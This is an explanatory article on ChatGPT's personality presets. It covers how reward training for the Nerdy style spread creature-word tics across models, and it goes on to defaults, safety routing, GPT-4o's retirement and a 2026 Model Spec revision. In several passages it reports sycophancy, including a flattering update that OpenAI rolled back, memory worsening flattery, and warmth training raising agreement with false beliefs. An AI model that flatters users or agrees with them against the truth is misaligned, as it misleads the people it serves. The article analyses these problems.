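OpenAI also described how later training can reinforce a habit like this. Training rewards playful answers, some of which happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily, even if the original reward no longer applies.

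When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even compared with GPT-5.4's answers outside the Nerdy preset. ChatGPT never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, so the preset's prompt could not have caused the increase. The word "gremlin" also appears on OpenAI's help page, where the sample Friendly answer to a question about teaching a raccoon tennis predicts "a fuzzy chaos gremlin who enjoys smacking at balls for treats."

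This is good evidence that training for a style that few people use can change how ChatGPT speaks to everyone. It doesn't come from a controlled experiment, so something else in training could have increased mentions of the creatures both with and without the Nerdy prompt. A stronger test would train two copies of the same model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their answers under the default personality. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training.

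The case also doesn't show that warmth or agreement would spread in the same way. A model can mention goblins in almost any answer, but agreement depends on what the user has said and whether it is true, and OpenAI has other reward signals that penalize flattery. Still, nothing about the mechanism is specific to goblins. If OpenAI rewards a model for sounding friendly when a user selects Friendly, it would make sense to check whether the model also becomes more agreeable for people who use Default. That change would be harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which can be counted with a word search.

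#### The fixes

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on March 17, 2026, and moved its users to the default personality. In the release note, OpenAI said this would "simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. OpenAI published its explanation on April 29. Turley was still running ChatGPT then, but the post lists only OpenAI as its author.

OpenAI withdrew the preset, which removed its prompt, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. The company also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, to address the habit in the model itself. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

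Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them there. It also published a command that removes the instruction for Codex users who liked the goblins. The investigation gave OpenAI's researchers new tools for auditing model behavior and tracing problems to their source.

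## Whether one default personality can suit everyone

Turley's case for letting users choose ChatGPT's style starts from the fact that people disagree. According to Transcripts Wiki's *Nick Turley*, he studied philosophy and computer science and wrote his senior thesis on whether rational people can disagree. On OpenAI's podcast in July 2025, the host, Andrew Mayne, asked how hard ChatGPT should push back on someone convinced the world is flat, and whether it should treat religious beliefs differently. Turley replied that rational people can disagree about how the model should behave in such cases.

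If so, OpenAI can't defend a default by saying that every reasonable person would choose it. Turley's answer was to keep the defaults neutral, publish the rules and let users bring their own values "to some extent", so that someone who dislikes the default can change at least part of it.

He and Chen were mainly discussing political bias and contested beliefs, where neutrality has a fairly clear meaning. ChatGPT can describe both sides of a dispute over taxes without endorsing either. A neutral amount of warmth is harder to define, because even a reply with no friendliness has a style, which Turley likes and many users don't. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the document, describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Turley's argument is a good reason for OpenAI to make the style adjustable, but it doesn't establish what the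 default tone should be.

When OpenAI rolled back the flattering update in April 2025, it wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control where that was "safe and feasible", and said it was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into the default. After the GPT-5 backlash that August, Altman said OpenAI had learned that it needed to let each user customize the model's personality more. Turley also supported customization, but he was warier of adding settings.

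### Simple for most people, adjustable for the rest

Turley told Heath he wanted ChatGPT to be simple and configurable, like macOS, Apple's computer operating system. Most people use a Mac without changing much, he said, but anyone who wants to can go into the settings or open the terminal, a window for typing commands. He wanted ChatGPT to offer similar flexibility, including for people who want to pick their favorite model.

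He thought a product should serve both the average user and the power user, and that aiming for the "uncanny middle" between them was usually a mistake. OpenAI would "keep the simplicity for the 90 percent" and give a vocal minority the full list of models. The 90 percent seems to have been a figure of speech.

"Typically, I hate putting in a setting just because people can't agree," Turley said. Each setting gives users one more thing to understand and can let a company avoid deciding what a good product would do. He made an exception for the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-5 because opinion was so polarized. Some people loved the old model, while others insisted the new one was better.

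The comparison with macOS has limits. Changing a Mac's wallpaper doesn't affect its calculations, but a ChatGPT preset can change which facts fit into an answer. Training for the Nerdy preset also appears to have changed the model's style for people who never selected it. Nor did Turley think ChatGPT was as simple as the comparison suggests. In a March interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), he said it was still "a little bit too much like a computer terminal" and that most people were too busy to work out what to ask it for. People who don't know what the product can do are unlikely to look for a warmth control.

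### When is a menu better than a compromise?

When users' preferences are polarized, a default set at the average can suit nobody. As a hypothetical example, suppose users rate the warmth they want from 0 to 10, and 60% want a 2 while 40% want an 8. OpenAI might set the default at the average, 4.4, which would be 2.4 points too warm for the majority and 3.6 points too cool for everyone else.

One way to score a default is to square each user's miss, which makes large misses count for much more than small ones, and then take the average. For the compromise:

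0.6 × 2.4² + 0.4 × 3.6² = 8.64

Now suppose OpenAI sets the default to 2. The majority gets exactly what it wants, but the 40% who want an 8 are 6 points away from their preference, so the average squared distance across all users is 0.4 × 6² = 14.4. If a menu lets them choose 8, and a share *s* of them use it, the average falls to 14.4 × (1 − *s*). That beats the compromise only if *s* is more than 40%. Since this group is 40% of all users, more than 16% of everyone would have to choose the warm style from the menu.

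| Arrangement | Average squared miss | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 4.4, no menu | 8.64 | 2.88 |
| Default of 2, no menu | 14.40 | 2.40 |
| Default of 2, 40% of those who want warmth use the menu | 8.64 | 1.44 |
| Default of 2, 70% of those who want warmth use the menu | 4.32 | 0.72 |

The best default depends on the scoring, as the last column shows. If a miss of 6 points is only twice as bad as a miss of 3, a default of 2 beats the compromise even without a menu. Squaring the misses makes sense if a badly wrong tone upsets people or drives them away, as GPT-5's did for some users, while a slightly wrong one hardly bothers them.

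OpenAI could also offer a menu of styles alongside the compromise. If people used the menu at the same rate whatever the default, the compromise would still do better as measured by the squared gap between the style people get and the one they want. The case for choosing one side therefore depends partly on whether people who strongly dislike a default are more likely to change it than people who find it tolerable. That seems plausible, but people who dislike the default also have to know the menu exists.

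### How many people change the default?

The available figures suggest that few people choose any particular alternative, though they don't directly measure how many users change ChatGPT's style. In March 2026, Nerdy was one of seven alternatives to the default and accounted for 2.5% of responses. If all seven had been equally popular, together they would have produced 17.5% of responses, but in the illustration the warm option alone would have to attract 16% of users. The comparison is rough, because heavy users produce more responses and people can also ask for warmth through custom instructions or the separate trait controls.

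Low use of a menu doesn't show that people are happy with the default. Before GPT-5, users who wanted one of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had to select it from a list. Heath told Turley that OpenAI's own figures showed how little people used them. Turley said many users found the choice of models "really cognitively overwhelming" and had consistently asked OpenAI to choose for them. People may similarly put up with a tone they dislike because they don't know they can change it.

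ChatGPT could instead adapt its style without asking. In January 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2's default to be better at "adapting its tone contextually", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This addresses a possibility missing from the illustration, that one person may want a 2 when fixing a spreadsheet and an 8 after a funeral. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models trained to vary their tone by task were also more honest under pressure than models trained to be warm everywhere.

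Adapting to the person is riskier than adapting to the task. Turley told BG2Pod that personalization makes ChatGPT more relevant because "it gets to know you over time", and that it had materially increased how often people came back. But a model that learns what someone enjoys may learn that they enjoy agreement, just as a model trained on thumbs-up ratings may learn that users in general do. In its May 2025 review of the flattering update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

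### Should people get a style that may harm them?

Turley's argument for choice is strongest when the choice carries little risk for the user, as with shorter answers or fewer emoji. It is weaker for a lonely person who chooses the warmest style and then relies on ChatGPT instead of other people, because that person may sincerely prefer the style and still be worse off.

Turley told Heath that OpenAI would keep working until it could "unequivocally endorse the product to a struggling family member", such as someone lost in life or going through a breakup. Heath suggested that, by Turley's own account, ChatGPT hadn't met that standard. Turley wouldn't say so, though he acknowledged that it had sometimes fallen short of OpenAI's expectations.

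Turley rejected the idea of having ChatGPT refuse to discuss personal problems as a precaution. He called that "the easy way out" and said some people have nobody else to talk to and could benefit from a sparring partner. OpenAI had instead consulted more than 90 experts in over 30 countries, changed how the model handled some mental health situations, and added notifications to nudge extremely heavy users.

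The test is how ChatGPT treats someone in trouble, even if most people are fine, which is hard to reconcile with designing for the 90 percent. It also makes the default more important, because a person in crisis is unlikely to compare presets first. Someone who has already chosen a style may have done so for reasons that no longer apply.

OpenAI couldn't tell from retention whether ChatGPT passes. When BG2Pod's interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among possible measures of success, he put all of them on long-term retention, saying that people who come back after three months have had real problems solved. Retention is a better measure than a thumbs up, but someone who has become dependent on ChatGPT will also come back.

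OpenAI's rules set some limits on this choice. In September 2025 it revised the Model Spec to rank instructions by authority, with "root" rules at the top that nobody can override in a conversation. The next month it added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees ChatGPT as a companion. Users can still choose a friendly style, but not a companion that encourages them to withdraw from other people.

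### Safety routing

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could temporarily override a user's choice of model. Some GPT-4o users noticed and objected. Turley responded with a public explanation that acknowledged "the strong reactions to 4o responses" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Turley said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The system chose a model separately for each message, so a user could get one answer from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. He compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

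On October 3 OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model. They would now go to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, which could respond sooner. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant and said it now handled signs of acute distress just as well as the slower reasoning version.

Routing by message is a fairly narrow restriction, since the user's chosen model still handles everything else. But people who valued GPT-4o mainly for emotional conversations lost it for those conversations. Routing can also mistakenly interrupt a harmless conversation about feelings or miss a person in danger.

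The objection about disclosure is harder to answer. Turley had argued for openness about how OpenAI steers its models, and he explained the routing publicly, but users had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask about it. A short notice beside each rerouted answer would have been more consistent with his argument, even if OpenAI had good reason not to let people turn the routing off.

### The end of GPT-4o

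OpenAI later removed GPT-4o as an option. In August 2025, Turley had told Heath that he'd "love to keep it around" if there was no major reason to retire it. He said that if OpenAI ever did retire it, the company would tell people when and how, as it already did for developers and enterprise customers.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. In *Deprecations*, its policy page for developers who build on its models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, barring safety or legal problems. OpenAI kept Turley's promise of a warning, but the warning was much shorter than developers can now expect. It gave more notice for some later retirements, with 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

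OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by March, so that would be roughly 900,000 people if the percentage refers to weekly users, and fewer if it refers to daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could select it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users". It said subscribers had asked in August for the model's return because they needed time to move creative work to another model and liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now choose the Friendly style or increase warmth and enthusiasm.

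The new controls help people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, but a preset on a different model can't fully satisfy someone attached to the old one. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, its first model with the warmer default, on March 11, less than a month after it retired GPT-4o. A user can keep the same preset for years while the model behind it changes several times.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, when Turley no longer ran ChatGPT, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

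The revision dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. ChatGPT's style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and a new subsection explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand those preferences. This goes further than Turley's macOS comparison, in which the user changes the settings, because the model is supposed to work out many of them itself.

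Objectivity has stronger protection. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't do so just because they would probably like to hear it. ChatGPT may therefore become chattier with someone who seems to like that tone, but it shouldn't agree with them more because they like agreement. This is a sensible line between warmth and sycophancy, but it's less certain that training can keep to it, since the Oxford study found that making models warmer also made them agree with more false beliefs.

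Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Some defaults are easier to change than others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a user can override a "user-level" principle by explicitly saying so, while context alone can be enough to override a "guideline".

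The Spec also covers cases where what someone wants now may not be good for them. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against optimizing for immediate approval, but also against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision they have already made. This approach respects people's choices without assuming they are all wise, but it helps less with dependence that develops over months, because there is no single moment for a warning.

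Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI cut too much. The previous version had whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and also mentioned kindness. He objects to treating their removal as a cut to style guidance, writing that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." The disagreement matters for the default personality because users can choose how formal a model is, but someone still has to decide how it should treat a person who has expressed no preferences. Part of OpenAI's answer is the new value of care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

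Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with it. On the day it published the revision, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, shows that the change applied to free, Go and signed-out users. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, so ChatGPT's default personality now depends partly on a person's plan.
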